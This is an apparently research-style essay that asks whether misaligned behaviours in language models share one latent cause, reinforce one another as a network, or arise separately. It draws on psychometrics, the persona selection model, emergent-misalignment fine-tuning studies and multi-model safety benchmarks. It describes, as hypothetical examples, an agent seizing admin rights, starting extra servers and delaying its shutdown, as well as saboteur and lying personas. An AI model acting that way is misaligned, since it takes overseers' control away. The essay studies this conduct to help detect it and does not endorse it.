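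*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. People may write formally at work and casually to friends, but persona and situation together predict what they do. A character's ambition, for example, affects how they talk in meetings, treat rivals and respond to being replaced. If a model stores its estimate of that ambition in one place and uses it to predict all three behaviors, changing the estimate will change all three predictions.

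*R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's persona to its task, writes this as

$$\pi(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q(z \mid x, p)\,P(\tau \mid x, z)\,dz,$$

where $x$ is the task and context, $p$ is a description of the desired persona, $z$ is the persona the model adopts and $\tau$ is the resulting behavior. The term $q$ gives the weight on each persona, and $P$ describes how that persona behaves. The formula resembles the item response model, with $z$ in the place of $\theta$. But it does not require the behaviors to be independent once $z$ is fixed, so behaviors could still influence one another within a persona. The paper also notes that the formula describes what the model does overall and need not correspond to separate parts inside it.

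Training on prediction rewards a model for having information about the speaker in any usable form. The model might store this information as one variable, as several, or as many associations between particular behaviors. The argument therefore suggests that the model likely represents the speaker in some way, but it does not establish that one variable carries a given trait.

After pretraining, developers train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. The formal statement in *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about this character. If the training rewards response $y$ to input $x$, personas that would have given that response gain weight:

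$$P(z \mid x, y) \propto P(z)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a shift in the weight a model gives to different characters. Suppose the model starts with 99% of its weight on a conscientious programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of tasks, and 1% on a saboteur, who does so in half. One example of insecure code raises the saboteur's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Real training shifts the weights far more gradually, but a narrow lesson could still have broad effects because a saboteur would also give harmful medical advice. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it and the weights would barely change. In fact, models trained on the same code with such a request added do not become broadly misaligned.

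Marks and colleagues give other cases that fit this account. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying there are 38 US states. It is hard to see how using an old bird name could cause that answer, but a speaker from the period would do both. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, so a description of the speaker was enough to change its behavior without any training examples of German responses.

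### What the persona selection model leaves open

In Marks and colleagues' model, training leaves a distribution over personas, and the conversation shifts the probabilities further. They do not claim that the Assistant is a single, consistent persona. Each persona also has many traits, so the model does not imply that power seeking, resource acquisition and shutdown resistance all depend on the same trait.

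They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior personas explain. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. At the other, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple router, a mechanism that switches between personas to get some result.

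A router could produce a behavior that no persona's traits explain. In one of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that second case, making the personas more honest would not correct the deception, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

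Some of their own results count against the simplest version of the operating system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks it received. When heads led to a task it preferred and tails to a harmful one, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pretrained version typically wrote each near 50% of the time. So the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Other researchers have found features that exist only after the later training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

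Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their model look stronger than it is. They also note that networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue goals without having personas. Much longer training on tasks might therefore weaken the role of personas, though the researchers had not noticed this during 2025.

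### What the account commits its holder to

Anyone who holds the latent-cause account for a trait needs to identify the variable inside the model, using more evidence than the correlations between the behaviors. For emergent misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed a "toxic persona" feature as this variable in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The feature came from a dictionary they had trained on pretraining data.

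The variable must also be present before the behaviors it causes. Within a run, its value has to change before the model seeks power. If it changes only afterward, it may be a record of what the model has done. The persona selection model implies that the variable should usually appear in training before the Assistant does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four traits within the first 0.22% of the language model OLMo-3's pretraining, and these directions remained largely effective for steering the model after its later training. This supports the timing claim, but a direction that exists early could still be one of several causes.

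Finally, changing the variable should move each behavior in proportion to its loading. If $\theta$ rises by $\Delta$, the expected score for behavior $i$ rises by $\alpha_i\Delta$. The developers can estimate the loadings beforehand, because under a single cause $\alpha_1^2 = r_{12}r_{13}/r_{23}$. With the correlations given earlier, this is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so power seeking has a loading of 0.9. Evasion has a loading of 0.6, so an intervention on $\theta$ that raises power seeking by 0.45 should raise evasion by 0.30.

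For yes-or-no behaviors, the rule applies to the log odds, which change by $2\alpha_i\Delta$ in the item response model. If two behaviors have equal loadings and the log odds of each rise by 1, a behavior that occurs in 50% of runs rises to 73%, while one that occurs in 1% rises only to 2.7%. Developers who compared only the percentages could wrongly conclude that the variable barely affects the rarer behavior.

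## The network account: the behaviors drive one another

Spearman took the correlations between mental tests as evidence of a general factor, but the same correlations can arise without one. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. Clean water allows more species to live in a lake, and having more species helps keep the water clean. Lakes that do well on one measure therefore tend to do well on the others. A factor analysis, which looks for latent variables that could account for a set of correlations, would find a general factor of lake health, but biologists explain these correlations by the interactions within each lake.

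### Intelligence without a general factor

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that mental abilities help one another grow, which they call mutualism. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. If $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, it grows according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\Big(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\Big) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j.$$

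The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit $K_i$, which might reflect the size or speed of the brain systems it uses. The rate $a_i$ sets how fast it grows. The second term is the help from other abilities, and $M_{ij}$ is the coupling from ability $j$ to ability $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j.$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit for each ability independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. With all couplings at zero, the abilities were uncorrelated. With every coupling at 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A second simulation, with no couplings but limits that correlated at 0.5, gave nearly the same results.

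We can see why by solving the equation for the final levels. With 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05,

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\sum_j K_j}{1.05}.$$

Every ability now depends on the sum of all 16 limits, so this sum looks like a general factor. However, high scorers don't all share a single property. One person may have a high sum because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language.

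In this formula, the correlations also depend strongly on the couplings. Couplings of 0.02 give correlations of only 0.07, while couplings of 0.06 give 0.87. Above about 0.067, the abilities would grow without limit. If an experimenter raised one ability's limit by 1, that ability would rise by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. With a general factor and no couplings, the others would not change.

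The model also fits some facts about development. Test scores from the first three years of life barely predict scores at age 18, and in the model, final levels don't depend on starting levels or growth rates. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. This is better evidence than correlations from a single date, but nobody intervened on the children's vocabulary, so something else, such as a stimulating home, might affect both vocabulary and reasoning.

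Schooling comes closer to an intervention. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, current evidence counts against a direct effect of education on a general factor. Mutualism would explain this easily, because lessons would improve particular skills, which might then improve others. But a general factor could also exist without responding to lessons. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that a century of research has produced no consensus on where the general factor comes from, and allows that a general factor and mutualism may both play a role.

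### Magnets and tipping points

The Ising model was built to describe magnets, in which many local influences produce one global state. As Epskamp and colleagues explain, each particle in a plate of iron responds only to its immediate neighbors and tends to align with them. Most of the particles can still end up pointing the same way, which makes the plate a magnet. Cooling the iron has the same effect as strengthening all the couplings between particles, so alignment that is patchy in hot iron can spread through the whole plate as it cools.

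Behaviors could line up in the same way. Suppose the developers score a large number of control-seeking behaviors, each of which makes all the others more likely. If a share $p$ of them occurs at one step, let the log odds of any one of them at the next step be

$$-4 + Cp + S,$$

where $C$ is the total strength of the couplings and $S$ is pressure from outside, such as an urgent deadline. Without pressure, about 2% of the behaviors occur at each step.

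With weak couplings ($C = 2$), a pressure of 1.2 raises the share to 6.5%, and the share returns to 2% when the pressure ends. With strong couplings ($C = 8$), the same pressure raises the share to 99%. When the pressure ends, the share falls only to 98%, because the behaviors now keep one another going. It would drop back only if the developers applied a negative pressure, below $-1.07$. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

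Borsboom makes hysteresis one of the principles of the network theory of mental disorders. Hysteresis would explain why post-traumatic stress can continue for years after the event that set it off. In his account, ordinary grief can involve the same symptoms as depression, but the links between the symptoms are too weak to sustain them, so the person recovers.

Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, simulated this process. They estimated a network of 14 symptoms from interviews with 8,973 twins, then multiplied all the couplings by 0.8, 1.1 or 2. In the weakest network, as many as seven symptoms appeared together and then went away without any outside change. The strongest network soon settled into a depressed state and never left it. When the researchers slowly raised the stress on that network, it jumped from no symptoms to all 14 at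 a stress level of about 2, and it didn't jump back until stress had fallen to about $-4$. Before each jump, the number of symptoms at one step became a better predictor of the number at the next, which could serve as an early warning.

The simulation shows that a network can behave like depression, but not that anyone's symptoms form such a network, because the couplings came from differences between people and the researchers chose the multipliers.

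### Changing the couplings

On the network account, a clinician can change a symptom, its trigger, or the link between two symptoms. In Borsboom's example, a man stays at home because he believes that others can hear his thoughts, and his isolation sustains the belief. Medication might suppress the belief directly. If drug use triggered the belief, giving up drugs would remove the trigger. Therapy might teach him to go out even when the belief returns, which would weaken the link between belief and isolation.

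Weakening a link should change the correlations even if each behavior remains about as common as before. In the chain from earlier, power seeking is linked to resource acquisition, which is linked to shutdown resistance. Removing the second link raises the overall rate of shutdown resistance only from 42% to 45%. But the model now resists shutdown 45% of the time whether or not it seeks power, whereas before it resisted 54% of the time when it sought power and 33% when it didn't.

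Removing a coupling from a network model and changing a loading in a latent-cause model both alter the correlations between behaviors, but in different patterns. Suppose power seeking, shutdown resistance and resource acquisition all have thresholds of zero and are linked by couplings of 0.5, so each pair correlates at 0.61. Removing the coupling between power seeking and shutdown resistance lowers their correlation to 0.21 and the other two correlations to 0.46. Lowering the loading of shutdown resistance in a one-factor model would instead weaken both of its correlations and leave the one between power seeking and resource acquisition unchanged.

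### The general factor of psychopathology

People with one mental disorder are more likely to have others, and Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a single factor, which they called p, underlies many disorders. In *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* (2017), van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues argue that the statistics give no reason to treat p as a cause. If all the correlations in a dataset are positive, it is mathematically guaranteed that researchers can group the variables into factors, and then group those factors, until they reach one general factor. Finding p therefore only confirms that the correlations are positive, which psychologists already knew.

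Van Bork and colleagues also object that p means different things in different models. In some models p causes the narrower factors, such as a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, while in others it is independent of them. The two kinds fit almost equally well, and in simulations the second tends to score better on fit measures even when the first produced the data.

As with extraversion, twin studies don't settle the question. Some of the correlation may come from how the disorders are defined. Insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration count as symptoms of both major depression and generalized anxiety disorder. Across pairs of disorders, the number of shared symptoms correlates at 0.62 with how strongly the disorders are associated.

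The same reasoning applies to a language model. If all of its bad behaviors correlate positively, a factor analysis will produce a general factor of misalignment whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

None of this is evidence for a network, since the equivalence holds in both directions. In *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress*, Fried (2021) found that a one-factor model fitted data from a simulated network almost perfectly, and that a network model fitted data from a single factor just as well. *Don't blame the model* (2018) argues that common-cause models are not inherently flawed, and that contrasting networks with them has led to an unrealistic view of what it takes to test a network.

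De Boer, de Bruin and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* that supporters of the theory often defend a link between symptoms because it is plausible, as it is for insomnia and fatigue, but that plausibility is weak evidence of influence. Borsboom himself defines two symptoms as linked if intervening to change one would change the probability of the other. De Boer and colleagues accept this standard but doubt that psychiatry can easily meet it. Many treatments are fat-handed, meaning that they affect several things at once. A support group, for example, might encourage people to take their medication, but it also provides company. Some symptoms, such as low mood and loss of pleasure, may overlap too much for anyone to change one without the other.

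Loops create another problem. If insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue in turn causes insomnia, a treatment for insomnia has to work against the loop and may not hold insomnia at the chosen level. One solution is to treat Monday's insomnia and Tuesday's insomnia as different variables, so that each cause comes before its effect, but researchers seldom know the right time steps for a person. In a language model, they know the exact order of computation, and behaviors could influence one another through three routes in that computation.

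### Within a single pass

To choose one token, a model runs its input through all its layers once, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. Suppose that a state related to power seeking appears at layer 10, one related to resource acquisition at layer 20 and one related to shutdown resistance at layer 30. Each state can influence later ones but not earlier ones in the same pass. The model might represent power seeking again at layer 40, where the shutdown state could affect it, but the number of layers limits how many times the behaviors can influence one another in this way.

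The developers could test this route by adding the power-seeking direction at layer 10 and measuring the shutdown state at layer 30. If an appetite at layer 5 drives all three behaviors separately, the shutdown state should not change. If it does change, they could repeat the run while patching in the ordinary value of the resource state at layer 20. If the effect then disappears, it depended on the resource state.

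Researchers would also need to check that the directions don't overlap, as the symptoms of low mood and loss of pleasure do. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units along one immediately adds 3 units along the other. If the addition is made at layer 10, an effect already present at that layer comes from the overlap, whereas influence between the states would appear only in later layers.

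### Through text the model rereads

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a state at layer 30 can affect layer 10 one token later, but only through that token. Attention also lets later tokens use activations from earlier ones, but it never carries information from a higher layer to a lower one. In a long task, the input may include notes, files and the results of commands.

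This is enough to create a loop. On the first day of a task, the model asks for administrator rights and records in its log that it has them. After rereading the log, it starts extra servers. When a shutdown notice arrives, it delays the shutdown to protect the work on those servers, then writes that it needs wider permissions to prevent further interruptions.

Suppose each additional act of one kind leads, on average, to 0.9 additional acts of the next kind. In a loop of three behaviors, one request for power then leads to 0.73 further requests the first time around, and the effect fades after about 3.7 requests in total, including the first. If each act leads to 1.1 acts of the next kind instead, each time around the loop produces 1.33 times as many requests as the last, and the number grows until something else limits it.

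The developers could test this route by editing the log between passes. They might replace the sentence about administrator rights with a neutral one of the same length and see whether shutdown resistance falls. They could also give the log to a fresh, unsteered copy of the model. If the copy continues the pattern, the text alone was enough to sustain it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for symptom networks along this route by having models repeatedly answer questions based on their previous answers.

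A positive result could still have a latent cause. Under the persona selection model, a request for power is evidence about the character who made it. Rereading the request might raise the model's estimate of that character's appetite for control, which would then raise shutdown resistance. To separate the two explanations, the developers could have an administrator grant the rights without being asked. If resistance rises anyway, having power affects it. If resistance rises only when the log includes the model's request, the text is probably serving as evidence about the character. The appetite would then be a hub, a shared component that influences the behaviors and is influenced by them.

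### During training

Training on one behavior changes weights that other behaviors also use. Let $s_i$ be the log odds of behavior $i$ and $\nabla s_i$ its gradient, the list of how much $s_i$ changes with each weight. A small training step of size $\eta$ that raises $s_i$ changes behavior $j$ by about

$$\Delta s_j \approx \eta\,\nabla s_i\cdot\nabla s_j.$$

If the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.2, training that raises the log odds of power seeking by 2 raises those of shutdown resistance by about 0.4. A model that resisted shutdown in 10% of runs would then do so in 14%. For small steps of this kind, training shutdown resistance has the same effect on the log odds of power seeking.

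Behaviors can also drive one another through the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the model's own behavior affects what it learns from. A model that has learned to acquire servers will more often have servers to lose when it faces a shutdown. If avoiding the shutdown helps it finish the task, training strengthens resistance. A model that resists may keep its servers for longer, so acquiring them earns a reward more often too. This is the closest parallel to mutualism, in which abilities interact while they grow.

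The developers could test this with fine-tuned copies of the model. At regular intervals during training, they could save the copy that learns only to seek power and score it on the other two behaviors, using a copy trained on unrelated tasks for comparison. To isolate the effect of a copy's behavior on its own training data, they could train two more copies, one on its own attempts and one on a fixed set of attempts recorded beforehand. If shutdown resistance rose more in the first, that would suggest that its changing behavior contributed. A rise in the other behaviors would not by itself rule out a latent cause, because training on power seeking might have raised an appetite common to all three.

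Most experiments on a model's internals use a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. If developers steer power seeking in such a model and find no effect on shutdown resistance within a single forward pass, the two behaviors could still sustain each other through text the model writes and then reads, since that loop takes at least two passes. They could also have strengthened each other during training and now depend on separate mechanisms, just as two abilities might remain correlated in an adult after they stopped helping each other grow.

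## The separate-causes account: training and measurement produce the correlation

On the separate-causes account, the correlation between behaviors comes from how developers trained the models, how a judge scored them, or how capable the models are in general.

### Training, judges and capability

Scores may correlate across models only because some developers trained against power seeking, resource acquisition and shutdown resistance, while others trained against none of them. The common cause is then the developer's effort, which nobody could find by searching a model's activations.

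The judge, often another language model, can also make scores on different behaviors correlate. If it scores a polite tone as good conduct, it will give a polite model higher scores on every behavior. A judge that is equally harsh on every model lowers all the scores but doesn't make them correlate.

Capability is harder to classify because it belongs to the model. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a request hides a trap or that a user's claim is false, so it does better on tests of both caution and honesty. Capability can also make a model look worse, since a model that doesn't know how to rent a server will seem well behaved on a test of resource acquisition. In both cases, skill produces the correlation, not a desire for control.

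These influences can add up to something that looks exactly like a single trait. Let $x_{im}$ be the score of model $m$ on behavior $i$, with high scores for good conduct:

$$x_{im} = a_iT_m + b_iC_m + c_iJ_m + \varepsilon_{im}.$$

Here $T_m$ is the developer's training effort, $C_m$ is the model's capability, and $J_m$ is how favorably the judge reads the model's style. The $\varepsilon_{im}$ terms are unrelated to one another. If $T$, $C$ and $J$ are also unrelated and every variable has a variance of 1, two behaviors correlate at $a_ia_j + b_ib_j + c_ic_j$. If each influence accounts for 18% of the variance in every score, every pair of behaviors correlates at 0.54. A single factor with loadings of 0.73 implies the same correlations, so a one-factor model would fit perfectly.

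### Correlations across models, copies and runs

The developers could correlate power seeking with shutdown resistance across models from different companies, fine-tuned copies of one model, or runs of a single copy. The correlations may differ because different things vary in each of these populations. Across runs of one copy, the weights stay the same, so differences in training effort or capability can't produce a correlation. Differences in prompts still could, since a long task might bring out several behaviors at once, but the developers can check this by repeating a single prompt many times.

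Suppose half of all models seek power in 60% of runs and resist shutdown in 60%, while the other half do each in 10%. Within each model, the two behaviors are independent. If researchers pool the runs, they will find that models resist shutdown in 53% of the runs where they seek power, compared with 35% of runs overall. The correlation is real, but it arises only because a run with power seeking is more likely to come from the first group of models.

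The correlation within a model can even have the opposite sign from the correlation across models. If each run has a fixed number of steps, a model that uses them to rent servers has fewer left for delaying a shutdown. The two behaviors might then correlate negatively within every model, but positively across models because some developers' models do more of both.

Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Molenaar and colleagues that make the same point for people. Each simulated person's variation over time had its own structure, with one factor for some people and two or more for others. When the researchers compared people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even if most individuals had a different structure.

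### Must a latent variable be a cause within an individual?

Weinberger argued, in Borsboom's reconstruction, that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of that population, and therefore in at least one person. A psychologist who says that differences in general intelligence cause differences in test scores must then also accept a claim about individuals, for example that changing John's intelligence would change his scores.

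Borsboom replies that a latent variable represents only where a person stands relative to others. On a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 for John means that 84% of people are below him. An experimenter could lower his score to 0 either by making him less intelligent or by raising the average of everyone else. His test results would fall too, if they were also expressed relative to the population. Smoking is different, because whether John smokes doesn't depend on anyone else. Borsboom compares the latent score to first place in the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali, who won, might have finished second because he rode more slowly or because someone else rode faster.

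Borsboom defends this reading only as a logical possibility and doesn't find it plausible. He notes that looking for the neural basis of personality hardly makes sense if traits are purely differences between people.

The same problem arises for a factor found across language models. A model's position on the factor can fall because competitors released better models, even though its own weights stay the same and nothing in its activations would reflect the change. Researchers who look for the factor inside a model therefore assume that it also exists as a cause within that model, as Weinberger required. Developers who hope to repair a model by adjusting the factor make the same assumption, and correlations across models can't justify it.

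### One factor across 24 models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for a general trait of good or bad conduct. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviors, using 904 scenarios that often put the model under pressure over several turns. In one scenario, a user wants help making the finances look better for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past fundraising success when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 for the best conduct.

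The correlations between behaviors averaged 0.54, and 95% were positive. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. This first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and the next for 7.8%. They compare the first component to the general factor of intelligence.

However, as Borsboom (2006) points out, a principal component is a summary of the scores, like the "control score" described earlier, so it can't be their cause. The 60.2% also adds little information beyond the average correlation. With 37 behaviors and an average correlation of 0.54, the first component must account for at least $(1 + 36 \times 0.54)/37$, or 55%, of the variance. The three unrelated influences in the earlier example would give the same average correlation.

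All three accounts could produce this result. Models might differ in a single internal disposition to behave well. The behaviors might all strengthen one another about equally, forming a fully connected network, which would also look like one factor. Or some developers might train against more kinds of misconduct than others, a possibility Petrova and Burden raise themselves.

Their published scores fit the training explanation well. We calculate from them that the developer's identity accounts for about 85% of the variance in models' overall scores, whereas random groups of the same sizes would account for about 35%. The 24 models are therefore far from 24 independent cases. This doesn't rule out a latent cause, because developers also differ in data, methods and model size, and they might instill a single disposition to different degrees.

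Capability correlated at 0.72 with the general factor across the 19 models that had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the factor's variance, but with only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 16% to 78%. The remaining variance could come from safety training rather than from a disposition.

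The judge is a less likely explanation here. Each scenario tests one behavior, so a model's power-seeking in one scenario can't lower the honesty score the judge gives it in another. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the conversations as well. Their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72, and both rated Claude models above the others by about as much as Claude did. This is good evidence against favoritism, but weaker evidence against a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

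Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, and at −0.11 the loading is too small to put much weight on. With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the strongest negative correlation with self-preservation was −0.26. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But under their rubric, a model that supports keeping its own kill switch scores a 5, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models did slightly worse on this behavior.

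Power seeking had a loading of 0.74, so across these models it varied with most other kinds of misconduct, but it had no detectable correlation with self-preservation. A single appetite for control should drive both, so the missing correlation is some evidence against that explanation. It would be less surprising if developers train models to accept shutdown separately from other training.

### Three factors across 134 models

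Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached a different result with more models and fewer tests. They fitted an item response model to each of eight safety benchmarks to estimate one ability per AI model on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on these estimates for the 134 AI models with complete scores.

A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly, while a three-factor model explained 77% and fit well, although one of the methods for choosing the number of factors indicated two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

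Refusal strictness is the best candidate for a real trait. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). An influence that raised every score, such as general capability or a judge's good opinion of a model, couldn't produce these negative correlations by itself.

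A single internal threshold for refusing could produce a correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, because lowering it would make a model refuse more of both. On the network account, learning to refuse harmful requests would itself lead a model to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Separate mechanisms could also produce this correlation if cautious developers trained their models to refuse both kinds of request.

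The study also reduces the problem of a shared judge, since each benchmark comes with its own scoring method. HarmBench uses a language model and SORRY-Bench uses a different model fine-tuned for the task, yet abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. The contextual harm factor is less well supported because it rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program searches each answer for set phrases. These two might correlate partly because of how models word their refusals.

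Truthfulness shows how much the number of factors depends on which tests are used. In Petrova and Burden's data, honesty loaded 0.87 on the general factor. In their scenarios, honesty has a downside for the model, whereas TruthfulQA, one of the two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor, tests whether a model repeats falsehoods. Petrova and Burden cite earlier work finding that TruthfulQA scores rise with general capability. A model that scores higher may know more without being less willing to deceive.

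### One main component across fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuned copies come closer to an experiment, because researchers choose the training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code or bad legal advice, producing 104 copies. They scored each copy on eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and excluded questions on the subject of its training data.

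They measured each change as a fraction of the room left for the behavior to increase:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A behavior that rises from 10% to 55% of answers therefore has a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.23. Control copies, most of which were trained on the same prompts but with good answers, averaged −0.02, so the bad answers caused most of the change.

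The shifts in different behaviors were strongly correlated. The first principal component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviors loaded positively on it. The effective number of dimensions, computed from the eigenvalues as $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, was 1.63. It would be 1 if all behaviors moved together and 8 if they moved independently.

But Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shift before calculating these figures, so the remaining variation was mostly between the eight models given the same training. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift on every behavior, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any. The 77.5% may therefore largely reflect that some models change more than others under the same training.

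Other results in the study support this interpretation. Two of the datasets train sycophancy or hallucination directly. On questions about subjects not covered in the training data, Ministral's shift in the trained behavior was 0.68 for sycophancy and 0.995 for hallucination, while Qwen's was zero for both. These figures come from only 71 and 23 questions, but they suggest that Qwen hardly learned the behaviors it was trained on and so had little to generalize. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their LoRA setup had a limited effect on Qwen because it changed the attention blocks in only 16 of its 64 layers.

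Separate mechanisms could produce the large first component if training reached all of them in some models and none of them in others. A misaligned persona that some models adopt more readily would also produce it, as would behaviors that strengthen one another during training. A general loss of capability is a poor explanation, because changes in capability correlated only weakly with shifts in the four behaviors that such a loss was most likely to affect (the strongest correlation was −0.27).

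The differences between datasets, which the subtraction removed, are harder to explain with one latent cause. If each model had a single variable with fixed loadings, different datasets should shift its behaviors in roughly the same proportions. But among pairs of copies with the same overall rate of misalignment on eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Many of these pairs involved different base models, whose loadings might differ, but the datasets also had different effects when averaged over the same eight models. Insecure code and wrong mathematics both left the rate on the standard questions at zero, yet insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

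Even within one named behavior, fine-tuning affected some parts more than others. Across the study, it made models more likely to agree with a user's political views but barely changed how they responded when asked whether they were sure of an answer.

The first component captured deception and CBRN assistance least well. These behaviors might have their own mechanisms, but they were also the two on which the judges, overall, agreed least with a human rater. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.30 each for CBRN assistance. Measurement could make separate behaviors look connected, but it could also make a behavior look separate, because unreliable scores weaken correlations.

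## What each account predicts when the internals are changed

The latent-cause, network and separate-causes accounts can all explain why behaviors correlate, but they predict different results when someone sets a behavior from outside. The earlier chain of three behaviors gives exact numbers for these differences. Resource acquisition is directly linked to both power seeking and shutdown resistance, but those two are not directly linked to each other.

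### Forcing one behavior on

Left alone, the model resists shutdown with probability 0.417. Suppose the developers force resource acquisition on in every run, perhaps by patching in activations from a run in which the model had just decided to rent servers. On the network reading, shutdown resistance depends only on its one neighbor:

$$P(x_3 = +1 \mid do(x_2)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\tau_3+\omega_{23}x_2)}}.$$

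With a threshold of −0.1 and a coupling of 0.5, the probability of shutdown resistance rises to 0.690 if the developers force resource acquisition on and falls to 0.231 if they force it off. Power seeking has the same threshold and coupling, so its probability changes by the same amounts.

In the latent account, latent variables produce the same scores, and the behaviors don't affect one another. Forcing resource acquisition on or off overrides its usual causes without changing the latent variables, so the probability of shutdown resistance stays at 0.417. When the model acquires resources on its own, it still resists shutdown with probability 0.690, because the acquisition is then evidence of the latent variables' values.

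The network account also predicts that power seeking and shutdown resistance become independent once the developers hold constant the behavior that connects them. The latent-cause account predicts that they stay as correlated as before.

Forcing power seeking on has a weaker effect on shutdown resistance, because the influence has to pass through resource acquisition. In the network, resource acquisition rises from 0.405 to 0.670, and shutdown resistance becomes

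$$0.670 \times 0.690 + 0.330 \times 0.231 = 0.539.$$

If the developers also hold resource acquisition on, shutdown resistance stays at 0.690 whether or not they force power seeking. Indirect effects like this take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.539 from 0.417 at the 5% significance level, the developers need about 260 runs in each condition. They need about 85 if they compare forcing power seeking on (0.539) with forcing it off (0.330).

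Epskamp and colleagues make the same contrast with insomnia and feelings of worthlessness. Treating insomnia should also change the feelings of worthlessness if the two interact in a network, but not if a latent cause produces both. They add that a behavior's outside consequences don't count as evidence for either view. Insomnia causes bags under the eyes whether or not it belongs to a network. Similarly, a model that rents servers will run up a bill whether renting servers leads it to resist shutdown or a latent cause produces both behaviors.

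### Two-way influence and equilibrium

The network figures are based on the assumption that forcing a behavior changes the probabilities of the others exactly as much as observing it would. This holds if the couplings are symmetric and the behaviors have had time to settle. Suppose the model updates one behavior at a time, turning it on with the probability implied by its neighbors' current values. After many rounds, each pattern of behaviors occurs as often as the Ising model specifies. The developers force resource acquisition on by stopping the model from updating it, and the other two behaviors settle around the fixed value.

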